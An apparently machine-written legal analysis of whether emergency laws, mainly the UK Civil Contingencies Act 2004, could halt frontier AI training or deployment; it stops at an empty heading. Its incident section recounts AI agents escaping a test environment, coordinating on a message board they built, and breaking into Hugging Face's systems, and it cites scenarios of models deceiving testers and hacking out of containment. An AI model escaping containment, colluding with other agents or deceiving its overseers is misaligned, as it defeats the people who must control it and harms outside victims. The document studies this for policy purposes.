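# Can general emergency laws halt AI training or deployment? The legal analyses and the gaps they find

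## What general emergency laws are for, and how they can be tested against an AI crisis

Emergency laws give governments extra powers in a crisis. Many countries outline these powers in their constitutions. International IDEA's *Emergency Powers in Constitutions* lists what such provisions typically permit: protecting lives and property, keeping essential services working, concentrating decisions in the central executive, and sometimes suspending certain rights or delaying elections. The details are usually in ordinary Acts of parliament. An Act that covers any serious crisis, whatever its cause, is called a general emergency statute or an all-hazards statute. Legislators wrote these Acts mainly with floods, wars, strikes, epidemics and shortages in mind.

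Lawyers and policy researchers now ask whether the same Acts could stop a dangerous AI system. That would require a halt order, meaning a binding government order to stop training, offering or running an AI model. The likely targets are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The companies that make these models train and run them on private compute, meaning privately owned data centres and chips.

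The question is practical because little law has been written specifically for stopping AI. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. The US Congress has enacted no such law. In Britain, the law firm CMS expected no AI-specific legislation in the near term (*AI vs AI*, 2026). A bill reported before Congress in July 2026 would create a dedicated AI emergency power, letting the Department of Homeland Security order AI systems shut down in a crisis (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). The US order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 was an export-control measure.

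### How a general emergency statute works

Canada's *Emergencies Act* starts with a trigger, meaning the facts that must exist, or that officials must reasonably believe to exist, before they may use emergency powers. The Act defines a national emergency in part as "an urgent and critical situation of a temporary nature". The word "temporary" fits a flood better than a dangerous AI model, since the danger from a model may last as long as anybody holds a copy.

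The next step is a declaration. The Canadian cabinet must specify the special measures it expects to need and, if the emergency does not affect the whole country, the affected area. Under Justice Canada's text, the declaration takes effect on the day the cabinet issues it. Some statutes don't require a declaration. In Britain, ministers can make emergency regulations without one if certain conditions are met, and the first of the *Conditions for making emergency regulations* is that an emergency "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur". The words "is about to occur" are important for AI because the best time to stop a dangerous model may be before it has hurt anyone.

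The declaration then gives the government additional powers. Éducaloi's *The Emergencies Act Explained*, a plain-language guide to the Canadian Act, gives examples such as restricting travel and some public assemblies, securing protected areas, and taking over public utilities or services. People who disobey face fines and prison. None of these examples involves ordering a private company to stop a computation. The closest is the power over public utilities, but a government lawyer would have to argue that a commercial data centre counts as one.

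Time limits and review constrain emergency powers. A Canadian emergency declaration lapses after 30 days for a public order emergency and after 90 for a public welfare emergency, unless Parliament continues it. After the government declared a public order emergency on 14 February 2022, ministers had seven sitting days to put a motion before both Houses, with debate from the next sitting day until the vote, according to Courthouse Libraries BC's *Emergencies Act*. Either House can cancel a declaration, and the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms applies throughout. A Council of Europe checklist for assessing any country includes whether its parliament and courts can review the existence, duration and scope of an emergency. ICNL's *International Legal Framework Governing Public Health Emergencies* adds that people affected by the measures must have an effective remedy.

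Under this design, the government acts on the first day and answers for it afterwards, so the procedure is fast on paper. If a general emergency statute is slow in an AI crisis, most of the delay probably comes earlier, while officials find out what is happening and decide whether it meets the statute's trigger.

### What there is to stop, and who would receive the order

"Shutting down an AI" can mean at least three operations, and each puts the order on a different desk.

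An order to stop a training run is the simplest to describe. It goes to the developer, which can end the run. If the developer refuses and rents its chips, a second order could go to the cloud provider, which can cut off the machines. Ending the run still leaves the model weights it has already produced, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so a useful order would also have to cover storage and copying.

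Withdrawing a deployed model also begins with the developer, which can close its own service. But Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that copies may already run on infrastructure outside the developer's control. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect. The government would need to issue separate orders to cloud providers and companies that license the model.

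Switching off a data centre is the bluntest of the three. The order goes to the operator of the building, which gets its power from an electricity utility. The operator is often a colocation company, which rents space and power to other firms for their machines, so every other tenant loses service too. Cutting the grid connection may also fail to stop the machines. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. They conclude that if private firms in the United States would not act voluntarily, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast, and they would realistically have to go through the courts.

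Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, call the party with technical control at each level the "intervention owner", and note that this may not be the developer. Even under a statute that lets ministers "do what is necessary", an official would still have to find out where the incident comes from, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked before signing anything.

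### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had to stop its own AI system quickly, and how it did so is unusually well documented. The company was measuring how well two models could find and exploit software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI ran many copies of them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, in a test environment without open access to the internet. From 8 July agents got out through a flaw in an internal software store. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By OpenAI's account, they went from running code in one part of those systems to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

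Early reports described a single agent, as CMS still did on 31 July, but the August investigations found that many were involved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had made. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

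There were warnings before the break-in. In May, agents in training runs left notes for one another, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission, which an internal team noticed at around the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test run did not need to stop. OpenAI took the compromised software store offline on 5 July and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in without knowing its source, as Perez recounts, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. OpenAI stopped the tests the next day, reported that work on that family of models had been shut down by 23 July, and ended all training and use of the research model on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down one more version it had since found.

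METR's investigators looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, so the earlier warnings and the shutdown dates come from OpenAI's own account. If those dates are correct, even a government with full legal power to halt OpenAI's models could not have used it between 11 and 13 July, because nobody yet knew whose agents these were. OpenAI took ten days from the first alert to shut down the last version, even though it wanted to stop and accepted responsibility for the problem.

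### What the preparedness studies asked for

Two years before the incident, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined three emergencies for the US government. In the first, which is the most relevant here, a company uses a new model to speed up its own AI research. Tests suggest that the model is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably and may soon be able to hack its way out of the company's systems. The safety team asks for a slowdown or a pause, but the leadership refuses, arguing that a less careful competitor would get there first. Wasil and colleagues want the federal government, within 48 hours of detecting the danger, to halt development of the system, secure its weights and convene AI and national security experts.

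The passage names no statute under which an official would sign the halt order. Wasil and colleagues focus mostly on the earlier steps: whether the government hears of the danger, whether the warning reaches somebody senior, and whether anyone has a plan. They recommend measures including regular interviews with staff at AI companies, a hotline with trained experts, resident inspectors and emergency drills. Some of this is out of date, because the reporting duties they built on came from a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. They also warn that a company may have to tell the government about a dangerous result without having to do anything about it, and that warning still holds.

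The following year, RAND, a US research organisation, took up the problem in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The report defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. It found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should set off an emergency response, and it warns that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Its main recommendations are for developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures and for governments to consider mandatory reporting, but they do not include a power to compel a halt.

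A proposal from the same year, *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), comes closer to one. It would require developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency would coordinate an emergency containment where appropriate and have authority to gather information about the cause. Coordination works well with a company in OpenAI's position in late July. It is less clear what coordination achieves when the leadership has heard the warning and said no, as in Wasil and colleagues' scenario.

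### Two test cases

Applying the statutes to the same two invented cases allows them to be compared on equal terms. The training case follows Wasil and colleagues' scenario. The deployment case borrows from an example by Colgan and colleagues, in which a mid-sized firm runs a modified frontier model in a colocation building and the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. The deployment case's deadline reflects the pace of the Hugging Face break-in.

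| Fixed fact | Training case | Deployment case |
|---|---|---|
| State of the model | Still in training; no outside users | In public use for several months |
| Developer | A private company in the country or state whose law is under test | The same |
| Machines | One data centre in the same place; a cloud provider owns it and rents the chips to the developer | A cloud provider's data centre at home; a colocation building at home, where a licensee runs a modified copy; a foreign provider's data centre abroad |
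| Copies of the weights | Only in the one data centre | At all three sites |
| Evidence | The developer's own tests show the model deceiving testers and finding flaws in the software that contains it; an employee has given the results to the government | Logs from the victims point to the model; nobody yet knows which site drives most of the attack |
| Harm so far | None | Break-ins at a few hundred organisations; some hospitals and utilities out of service |
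| Time available | 48 hours, after which the developer will let the model run its own research | 12 hours before the attack is likely to reach the next group of services |
| Company's position | The developer refuses to pause | The developer will block accounts it can identify but will not withdraw the model; the licensee and the foreign provider have not replied |

Both cases are deliberately less severe than a civilisational emergency, in which, as Colgan and colleagues point out, people might quickly disregard legal obstacles. Law matters most in less extreme emergencies, where the danger is serious, the hardware can be identified, and everyone involved still expects to have to justify their actions in court. The July incident does not exactly match either case. The model was unreleased, as in the training case, but it harmed an outside company, and the developer cooperated.

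### Four questions for each statute

Critics of general emergency statutes call them uncertain, narrow, slow and easy to challenge in court. Each criticism is more useful when a lawyer turns it into a question about a particular statute.

The deployment case appears to meet the trigger easily, since hospitals are already failing. The training case is hard because the only evidence is a set of test results, and experts may disagree about what they show. A broad reading of "about to occur" would help the government, but it raises the central objection in Frazier (2026), *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*. He fears that worry about catastrophic AI risk will make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any actual emergency. Any reading of the phrase that covers the training case also lets a government act on a forecast, which may be wrong or may merely suit the government's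 purposes.

One test is whether an emergency power reaches private compute, which depends on the persons, property and places that an order can lawfully bind. A power to requisition property might cover a data centre but leave the developer free to move its weights elsewhere. A power to direct the developer might not bind the licensee in the colocation building. Most domestic powers do not extend to the foreign site in the deployment case, although the government may have some control over the developer that supplies it.

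A law's speed should be measured from the moment officials have the evidence until the chips stop. A statute can take effect on the day it is signed, and officials can still lose most of the 12 hours finding the right recipient for an order. In the training case, 48 hours is probably enough to draft an order if somebody has already settled which minister signs it and what it must contain. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) finds that even the current kill-switch proposals leave unclear who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

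The remaining question is enforceability, or whether the government can punish or overcome a company's refusal quickly enough to matter. A fine that arrives in a year will not deter a developer that expects to win a technological race this month, but the prospect of prison for a named executive might. Either side can also go to court. The government may seek an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) to make the company obey. The company may seek one to suspend the halt order, and in the training case a suspension of even two days would outlast the deadline. Some exposure to litigation is deliberate, though, because an emergency law that shut out the courts would deny the remedy that ICNL treats as a basic requirement. The fair test is therefore whether a halt order can stay in force while a judge considers it.

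## The United Kingdom's Civil Contingencies Act 2004

Britain's general emergency statute is the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. Part 1 requires councils, emergency services and similar bodies to plan for emergencies, and gives utilities and transport operators lesser duties to cooperate and share information. Part 2 lets ministers make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws that can take effect before Parliament votes on them. Roger Hargreaves, the Cabinet Office's director of civil contingencies, said in the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) that Part 2 descends from a 1920 Act that made the defence regulations of the First World War permanent. No minister has used Part 2, so no court has ruled on regulations made under it. Any account of how it would work in an AI crisis therefore rests mostly on the text, and a judge might read parts of it differently.

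### The definition of an emergency

Section 19 recognises three kinds of emergency: an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare, one that threatens serious damage to the environment, and war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. The human-welfare category is the useful one for AI. An event or situation falls within it only if it involves, causes or could cause loss of life, illness, injury, homelessness, damage to property, or disruption of communications, transport, health services or the supply of money, food, water, energy or fuel.

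The Act's list of harms does not include loss of human control over an AI system, data theft or election interference. A minister would have to argue that the model threatens one of the listed harms. This is easy in the deployment case, because hospitals and utilities are already out of service. The cause can also be abroad, provided the damage threatens the UK, so the foreign data centre in that case doesn't weaken the argument.

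Ministers can add to the list by order if both Houses of Parliament approve a draft first, but they can only add a "supply, system, facility or service" whose disruption will count as a harm. They could add data centres or payment networks, but not a model that deceives its testers. Part 1 lets ministers specify by order that a class of events counts as an emergency for planning purposes. Part 2 gives them no such power, so the government cannot settle the status of the training case in advance without a new Act.

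### Who can sign, and on what conditions

Under section 20, the monarch normally makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, on ministers' advice. If that would cause serious delay, the Prime Minister, any Secretary of State or the Treasury Commissioners can make the regulations instead. A delay counts as serious if it might cause serious damage or seriously obstruct efforts to prevent such damage. A single minister could therefore make the regulations in the deployment case, which has a 12-hour deadline, and probably in the training case too.

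The Act does not specify which Secretary of State should act on AI. British practice assigns each major risk to a lead department. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, defended that arrangement in the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) from 9 July, partly because departments hold the statutory powers. Part 2 of the Act is an exception, because any Secretary of State can use it. In a 12-hour emergency, that flexibility could help, or it could leave several departments waiting for one another.

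Section 21 sets three conditions for making emergency regulations. An emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur. The regulations must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate an aspect or effect of the emergency. The need for them must be urgent.

Emergency regulations under Part 2 can count as necessary even when another statute could do the job. A provision is necessary if relying on existing law would risk serious delay, if existing law might not be effective enough, or if officials cannot find out, without risking serious delay, whether existing law would work. Under this last ground, the more doubtful the government's other powers over AI companies are, the easier it is to show that emergency regulations are necessary.

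The minister must also sign a statement at the head of the regulations, and if the developer sues, its lawyers will start there. The statement must describe the emergency and declare that the conditions are met, that every provision is appropriate, that the effect is proportionate to the emergency, and that the regulations respect human rights. A minister who bypasses the Order in Council must also declare that waiting for one would cause serious delay.

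### What regulations may order

Under section 22, regulations may contain "provision of any kind that could be made by Act of Parliament", or anything the Crown could do under its prerogative powers. The section's examples include requisitioning, confiscating or destroying property, with or without compensation. Regulations may also override existing Acts, empower officials to issue written or oral orders, create offences and enable the deployment of the armed forces. The most useful power for a halt order is the power to prohibit "other specified activities", because a drafter can specify the training of a named model.

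A developer could argue that the word "other" limits the phrase, because it follows powers over movement, assemblies and travel, and British judges sometimes read general words at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind. The argument looks weak, because the list only gives examples and the general power comes before it.

Section 23 sets most of the limits. Regulations cannot conscript anyone, ban strikes, change criminal procedure, or amend Part 2 itself or the Human Rights Act 1998. The only offences they can create are disobeying or obstructing the regulations. The maximum penalty is three months in prison or a fine at "level 5", the top band of the scale for minor offences.

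The regulations must also state which parts or regions of the UK they cover, and require a minister to appoint a coordinator for each. A ban on copying model weights would need to cover the whole UK, so it would require coordinators for Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and each of the nine English regions. This requirement reflects the drafters' focus on floods and fuel shortages, but the Act does not require the appointments to be made before the halt takes effect.

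Emergency regulations last 30 days at most. A minister must lay them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. If Parliament is away for more than five days, it must return within five. Ministers should consult the devolved governments, but they can skip this in urgent cases, and a failure to consult does not invalidate the regulations. In both test cases, the deadline would pass before Parliament had to vote.

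Ministers can make new regulations when the old ones lapse, but only if they meet all the conditions again. By the third or fourth month, it would be hard to argue that the need was still urgent, since Parliament would have had time to pass a law. Ministers can use Part 2 to stop a dangerous model for some weeks, but keeping it stopped for a year would almost certainly require a new Act.

### A halt regulation in outline

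In the training case a minister could sign something like this. The last row adapts the draft to the deployment case.

| Draft provision | Basis in the Act | How secure it is |
|---|---|---|
| **Preface.** The emergency is a situation in which the developer intends, within 48 hours, to let a model that has deceived its testers and found flaws in its containment software run its own research. This may cause disruption of energy, communications and health services. | Sections 19 and 20(5) | The weakest point, because a court must accept that this situation "threatens" serious damage |
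| **1.** These regulations cover the whole UK and lapse after 14 days. | Sections 23(2) and 26(1) | Secure |
| **2.** The developer must stop the training run within one hour and must not restart it or train another model from its weights. | Section 22(3)(h) | Secure if the preface survives |
| **3.** Nobody may copy, move or give access to the weights. | Section 22(3)(h) | Secure if the preface survives |
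| **4.** The cloud provider must switch off the rented chips when an authorised official orders it to, orally or in writing, and must preserve the weights and logs. | Section 22(3)(a) and (k) | Secure if the preface survives |
| **5.** Authorised officials may enter the data centre and take possession of machines and storage. | Section 22(1) and (3)(b) | Secure for a short period; refusing compensation would invite a property claim |
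| **6.** The developer's chief executive must confirm in writing, within two hours, that the company has complied with 2 and 3. Disobeying any of these rules is an offence. | Sections 22(3)(i) and 23(4) | Lawful, but the penalties are low |
| **7.** The High Court may order anyone to comply and may hear any challenge. | Section 22(3)(n) and (5) | Probably secure |
| **8.** A senior minister must appoint the coordinators. | Section 24 | Secure; leaving it out would hand the developer a legal argument |
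| **9. Deployment case.** The developer must withdraw the model and end its licensees' access. The licensee must stop its modified copy. Network operators must block the addresses that an official lists. | Section 22(3)(a), (h) and (k) | Secure at home, uncertain abroad |

The power to give oral orders may be the most useful part of the draft. In the deployment case, nobody knows at first which site is driving most of the attack. A regulation that named one data centre might name the wrong one, and a second regulation would take more time. The minister can instead bind every UK operator that runs the model and let an official choose the targets by telephone as evidence comes in. The official still has to know who those operators are. The Part 1 list of responders includes electricity companies and public communications networks but has no category for AI developers or cloud providers, so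 those companies have no duty under the Act to plan for an emergency or share information with the bodies that do.

The draft leaves out deletion of the weights. Section 22 would allow it, and the weights would stay deleted after the regulations lapsed, because a lapse doesn't undo what officials did under them. But deletion cannot be reversed if the tests turn out to be wrong, and locked storage gives nearly the same protection for two weeks. A minister who ordered deletion on the first day would give the developer its best argument that the response was disproportionate. A ban on all frontier training in the UK would be open to a similar objection when the evidence concerns one model.

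### Whether a dangerous capability "threatens" serious damage

The Act defines an emergency as something that threatens serious damage, even if the damage comes later or never happens. The words "about to occur" are therefore less of an obstacle than they seem. If the situation at the data centre already threatens serious damage, an emergency is occurring now, and the minister doesn't have to prove that an attack is about to begin.

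The developer would reply that this reading puts Britain in a permanent emergency. Every chemical plant and every laboratory that stores dangerous viruses could cause one of the listed harms, yet Parliament can hardly have meant to let ministers close them all by regulation. "Threatens" must mean more than "could", because otherwise the words "about to occur" would add almost nothing.

That reply seems right about a capability taken alone. A model that can find software flaws is not an emergency if a cautious developer keeps it in a secure data centre. The training case adds a model that deceives its testers, flaws in its containment, a refusal to pause and a deadline, which together make the danger more immediate. The preface in the draft therefore describes the whole situation, not just the capability.

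The minister would still have to connect the model to one of the listed harms. The July break-in at Hugging Face supports that link, since it showed that models under test can get out and attack another company within days. It is weaker evidence that the damage would be serious, because it put no hospitals or power supplies out of action. Expert evidence on the link, perhaps from the government's AI Security Institute, would probably decide the case. Given the deadline and the developer's refusal to pause, the minister could argue that the trigger is met, with perhaps a better than even chance of success. The argument would be much harder to make if the developer had agreed to keep the model contained while outsiders checked the results.

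### Human rights and judicial review

A company can ask the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a minister acted lawfully. The Act requires only that the minister be "satisfied" that the conditions are met, but British courts still review judgements made under such wording. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, the House of Lords held that where a minister's judgement depends on facts, a court can check that the facts exist and that the minister took them into account properly. A minister who acted on one employee's leaked results without asking anyone to verify them would be open to legal challenge.

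The Human Rights Act lets British courts apply the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights. The most relevant one for a developer is the right to peaceful enjoyment of possessions, which protects companies as well as people. Governments may interfere with it in the public interest, but only in ways that are lawful and proportionate. A two-week pause with the weights kept safe would be fairly easy to justify, but confiscating a data centre without compensation would not.

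Section 30 strengthens this review by letting courts quash emergency regulations that breach Convention rights, even when the regulations amend an Act. If an Act of Parliament itself breaches those rights, a court can declare the breach but cannot strike the Act down. A halt order under Part 2 is therefore easier to overturn than the same order in an emergency Act.

Because of the 48-hour deadline, the order needs to stay in force while the judge considers the challenge. Regulations remain in force until a court suspends or quashes them, so the developer would have to ask for an urgent injunction. The judge would weigh the developer's loss of money, and perhaps of its lead over a competitor, against the irreversible damage the government warns of. A judge who found the government's evidence credible would probably leave the order in place until a full hearing. A minister could try to guarantee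 this by drafting a clause that bars injunctions, but section 22 requires whoever makes the regulations to consider the importance of letting the High Court hear cases about them. Such a clause might therefore make the regulations more likely to be struck down.

### Whether the penalties would deter a large company

The maximum prison sentence is three months, which is light for ignoring an order meant to prevent a catastrophe. The maximum fine, level 5, is £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland, but reforms that took effect in 2015 generally removed the ceiling in England and Wales, so a magistrates' court there could in principle fine a company any amount. A court would impose either penalty only after a trial, months too late to prevent the catastrophe.

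The draft puts a personal duty on the chief executive because prison is the better threat. The government could also ask the High Court to order compliance. Defying that order would be contempt of court, for which a judge can impose up to two years in prison and seize a company's assets. The three-month limit on prison sentences applies to offences that the regulations create, and contempt is older than the Act, which answers the objection a developer might make that the court order is a way round the limit.

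In the training case, the government may not need to deter the developer, because a cloud provider owns the chips and has much less reason to risk prosecution. If the provider switches off the machines, the developer's refusal makes no practical difference. If the developer owned the data centre, officials could enter and seize the machines, with police or soldiers if necessary. Critics are right that the penalties are weak, but this matters much less when the government can get the hardware switched off or seized.

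### Whether regulations can bind a developer with servers abroad

The government's legal position is much weaker if the hardware is overseas. The Act extends to the UK. An emergency's cause may lie abroad, but the only places beyond the land where section 22 expressly lets regulations take effect are the territorial sea, fishing limits and the continental shelf. Regulations must also name the parts or regions of the UK where they have effect. A developer would argue that if Parliament had wanted ministers to give orders about a data centre in Virginia, it would have included a power to do so. The government would answer that regulations may do whatever an Act of Parliament could do, and Parliament can legislate for conduct abroad. British courts generally presume that a law does not apply abroad unless its wording shows otherwise, so the developer probably has the better argument when the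 order is addressed to a foreign company.

Regulations could still bind people in Britain who control machines abroad. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London. If a London company were training a dangerous model on rented machines in the United States, regulations could require its directors to end the run, because the duty would fall on people in the UK. The directors could do this from their office. If they refused, though, no British official could go to the data centre and shut the machines down. The government would have only the penalties to rely on, and their weakness is a real gap in this version of the training case.

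In the deployment case, the domestic developer must end the foreign provider's licence and any technical access the developer controls. But the provider already has a copy of the weights and can keep running it. Regulations could require British networks to block traffic from the foreign site. This might protect some future victims, but an attacker can often route around a block. Stopping the machines would require the foreign government's help.

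### Why ministers have never used these powers

In July 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) confirmed that no government had used Part 2 in the 22 years since the Act passed. It describes the powers as a last resort and tells planners not to assume that ministers will make them available. It favours laws written for a particular sector, such as energy or water, because Parliament has already examined whether the powers in those laws are proportionate, and because the people who must use or obey them know what they contain.

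These reasons are sensible, but they don't apply well to AI. Officials facing a fuel shortage can use a tested statute instead of Part 2, but there might be no other law they could use to stop a dangerous training run. Their habit of avoiding Part 2 would then be a weakness, because they have never practised using it. Dame Angela Eagle, the Security Minister, told the National Resilience Committee that she hoped the powers would stay unused.

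In March 2020, Parliament responded to COVID-19 by passing the Coronavirus Act in under a week, and ministers imposed the English lockdown under a public health Act from 1984. The Cabinet Office does not separately explain why the government avoided Part 2 that year, but the text of the 2004 Act suggests why. Ministers had an existing law they believed was adequate, had time to pass another, and expected the crisis to last far longer than 30 days. A government that had watched an AI danger grow for months could also have difficulty using Part 2, since a judge might ask why it had not gone to Parliament sooner.

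Parliament can also legislate quickly. On a Saturday in April 2025, it passed an Act in a single day that let ministers direct steel companies, to keep the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe running. With 48 hours' notice, ministers could ask Parliament for a similar Act covering a training run, which would be harder to challenge than regulations. Expecting one within 12 hours would be very optimistic. Ministers could also sign regulations on the first day and ask Parliament for an Act within the week.

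The public inquiry into COVID-19 similarly recommended, according to the Cabinet Office, that the government review whether Part 2 could serve as a temporary framework in the early stages of a serious emergency, until Parliament passes a more specific law with proper safeguards. The inquiry was considering pandemics, but the arrangement would work at least as well for halting AI training.

### The 2026 review

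The law requires a review every five years of the regulations that support Part 1, and the government has chosen to include the whole Act. Field reports in *A strong foundation for national resilience* that the last review, in 2022, found "no material appetite" for a fundamental overhaul. The current review began with a call for views, which opened on 14 July 2026 and closed in early October. The Cabinet Office promised a response within 12 weeks, by late December, and the review is due in 2027. Any change to the Act would need a new Act of Parliament.

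Only three questions in the call for views concern Part 2. One asks whether the conditions for making regulations, which the Cabinet Office calls the "triple lock", are still appropriate. Another asks how well the powers work for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the third invites other comments of up to 250 words. None is about AI, penalties or companies with servers abroad. The government seems to address AI risk elsewhere. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) has a paragraph on AI that covers jobs, social trust, deepfakes and cyberattacks, but not a system that its developer cannot control.

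The Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026), published on 16 November, found that the government "appears complacent" and that legislation needs updating. *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) quotes the committee's finding that the legislative programme "is not keeping pace" with the problems the inquiry identified. The committee's summary highlights gaps in areas such as medical supplies and cyber security. The committee recommends a Cabinet minister solely responsible for resilience and a legal duty on companies to stress-test themselves, but none of the recommendations in its summary would change the emergency powers.

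Hargreaves, who is responsible for delivering the review, gave the most relevant evidence. He told the National Resilience Committee that the legislation's general wording is useful because it "allows us to do a lot". He also said officials are still working on the problem that a business can make a decision that is rational for itself but has wider effects that lead to an emergency, much as a factory can pollute a river. Existing powers are "very general", he said, so officials are asking whether the government needs to be able to step in when a business "is doing something that might lead to an emergency". He did not mention AI, but his description closely fits the case of AI training. Such a power could apply before anyone had to prove that an emergency existed, which is where Part 2 is least certain.

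## The British argument that ministers lack usable powers

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, had already answered yes to Hargreaves's question in the case of AI. In September 2025 it published *Preparing for AI security incidents*, by its director of AI policy, Tommy Shaffer Shane. TIME, which saw the report before publication, counted 34 proposals that the Centre wanted in the government's long-delayed AI bill.

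### What the Centre for Long-Term Resilience asked for

The emergency proposals would let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct their actions, and restrict access to their models during a crisis. Companies would also have to report serious incidents, and officials would hold regular exercises. The power to demand information matters most in the training case, where the government knows about the test results only because an employee passed them on. A power to direct companies could support a halt order in either case, but restricting public access would not affect a model that has no public users yet.

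The report's central claim is that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". Nathan Gevao quotes this claim in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary published by the law firm Burges Salmon, but neither he nor TIME mentions any analysis of particular statutes behind it. Shaffer Shane was more cautious, telling TIME that relying on laws that are 20 or 50 years old is "not necessarily going to be the best approach" and that ministers might try to use powers that turn out to have no effect.

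Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act lets ministers ban a named training run if they can show that an emergency exists, so the claim that they have no power is too strong. A more cautious version of the argument is easier to defend, because Part 2 is untested and the Cabinet Office prefers laws written for a particular sector. Frontier AI has no such law, which is a good argument for writing one.

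Shaffer Shane's plan seems to be mainly about deployment, and he did not present it as a way to prevent dangerous training. He told TIME that preparing for emergencies means accepting that "more dangerous models" will be in wider use than anyone would ideally want.

### Older laws that ministers could try

In June 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, went further, telling fellow MPs that Britain "does not have the sovereign capability to pull the plug" in a dangerous AI cyber-attack, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). Several laws besides the Civil Contingencies Act are relevant to the legal part of that claim.

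Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 comes closest to letting ministers disconnect an AI system. It allows a Secretary of State to make the regulator, Ofcom, suspend or restrict a company's right to run a communications network or service, if the minister reasonably believes this is necessary for public safety or national security. An AI model probably isn't a communications service, because the definition covers carrying signals, but the internet provider that serves the colocation building in the deployment case certainly offers one. Ministers could have that connection cut, or perhaps stop British networks carrying traffic from the foreign site. The chips would keep running, and other tenants on the same connection would go offline too. In the training case, cutting the connection would not end the run, but it would make it much harder for anyone, or for the model itself, to move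 the weights out of the building.

Section 252 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister send a telecommunications operator in the UK a "national security notice" requiring any steps the minister considers necessary for national security. These can include steps for dealing with an emergency, as defined in Part 1 of the Civil Contingencies Act. "Telecommunications operator" is defined broadly and probably covers many cloud providers. A minister could therefore arguably use a notice to make a provider switch off one customer's chips, although the section's examples mostly concern helping the intelligence services.

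The problem with the notice is speed. The minister must consult the company, and a judicial commissioner, usually a retired senior judge, must approve the notice. The company can also ask the minister to review it and, at least under the Act's original terms, need not comply until the review ends. These steps could easily use up 48 hours.

Ministers can use the National Security and Investment Act 2021 when somebody gains control of a company or an asset and the change may threaten national security. Assets include software and algorithms, so a licence to use model weights can count as gaining control of an asset. The first deal ministers blocked under the Act, in July 2022, would have licensed vision-sensing technology from the University of Manchester to a Beijing company. In the deployment case, a minister could call in the licences for the model and try to freeze their use during the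 investigation. Breaching an order under the Act can lead to up to five years in prison, compared with three months for breaching emergency regulations.

The Act is a poor fit for training, because the developer built the model itself rather than acquiring it. A lawyer might argue that renting the chips was an acquisition, since a right to use equipment can count as control. But the danger comes from the model and would be the same whoever held the hardware.

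The network security rules help least. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services and many cloud providers to protect their own systems, with fines of up to £17 million. A regulator could use them to make a hospital fix the vulnerabilities an attacker is exploiting, but probably not to stop the attacker's computation.

The best existing power for stopping AI training may be section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. It allows an inspector who believes that an activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury to serve a prohibition notice that stops it immediately. Employers owe duties under the Act to the public as well as to their staff. In a 1993 case about bacteria in the Science Museum's cooling towers, the Court of Appeal held that prosecutors had to show only a possibility of danger to the public, not that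 anyone had been exposed. If a company appeals against a prohibition notice, the notice stays in force unless the tribunal suspends it. Defying a notice can bring up to two years in prison.

Serving such a notice on an AI developer would be an unusual use of the Act. Inspectors are familiar with hazards such as scaffolding and chemical plants, but not with AI models that deceive their testers. A tribunal might also doubt that Parliament meant the Act to cover injuries from a future cyberattack. Ministers could not order the Health and Safety Executive to serve the notice, because the Act bars them from telling it how to enforce the law in a particular case. Even so, British law has long let officials halt private activity quickly, without declaring an emergency, when they expect it to cause harm, though using that power to stop a computation would be new.

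### Amendment NC12, clause by clause

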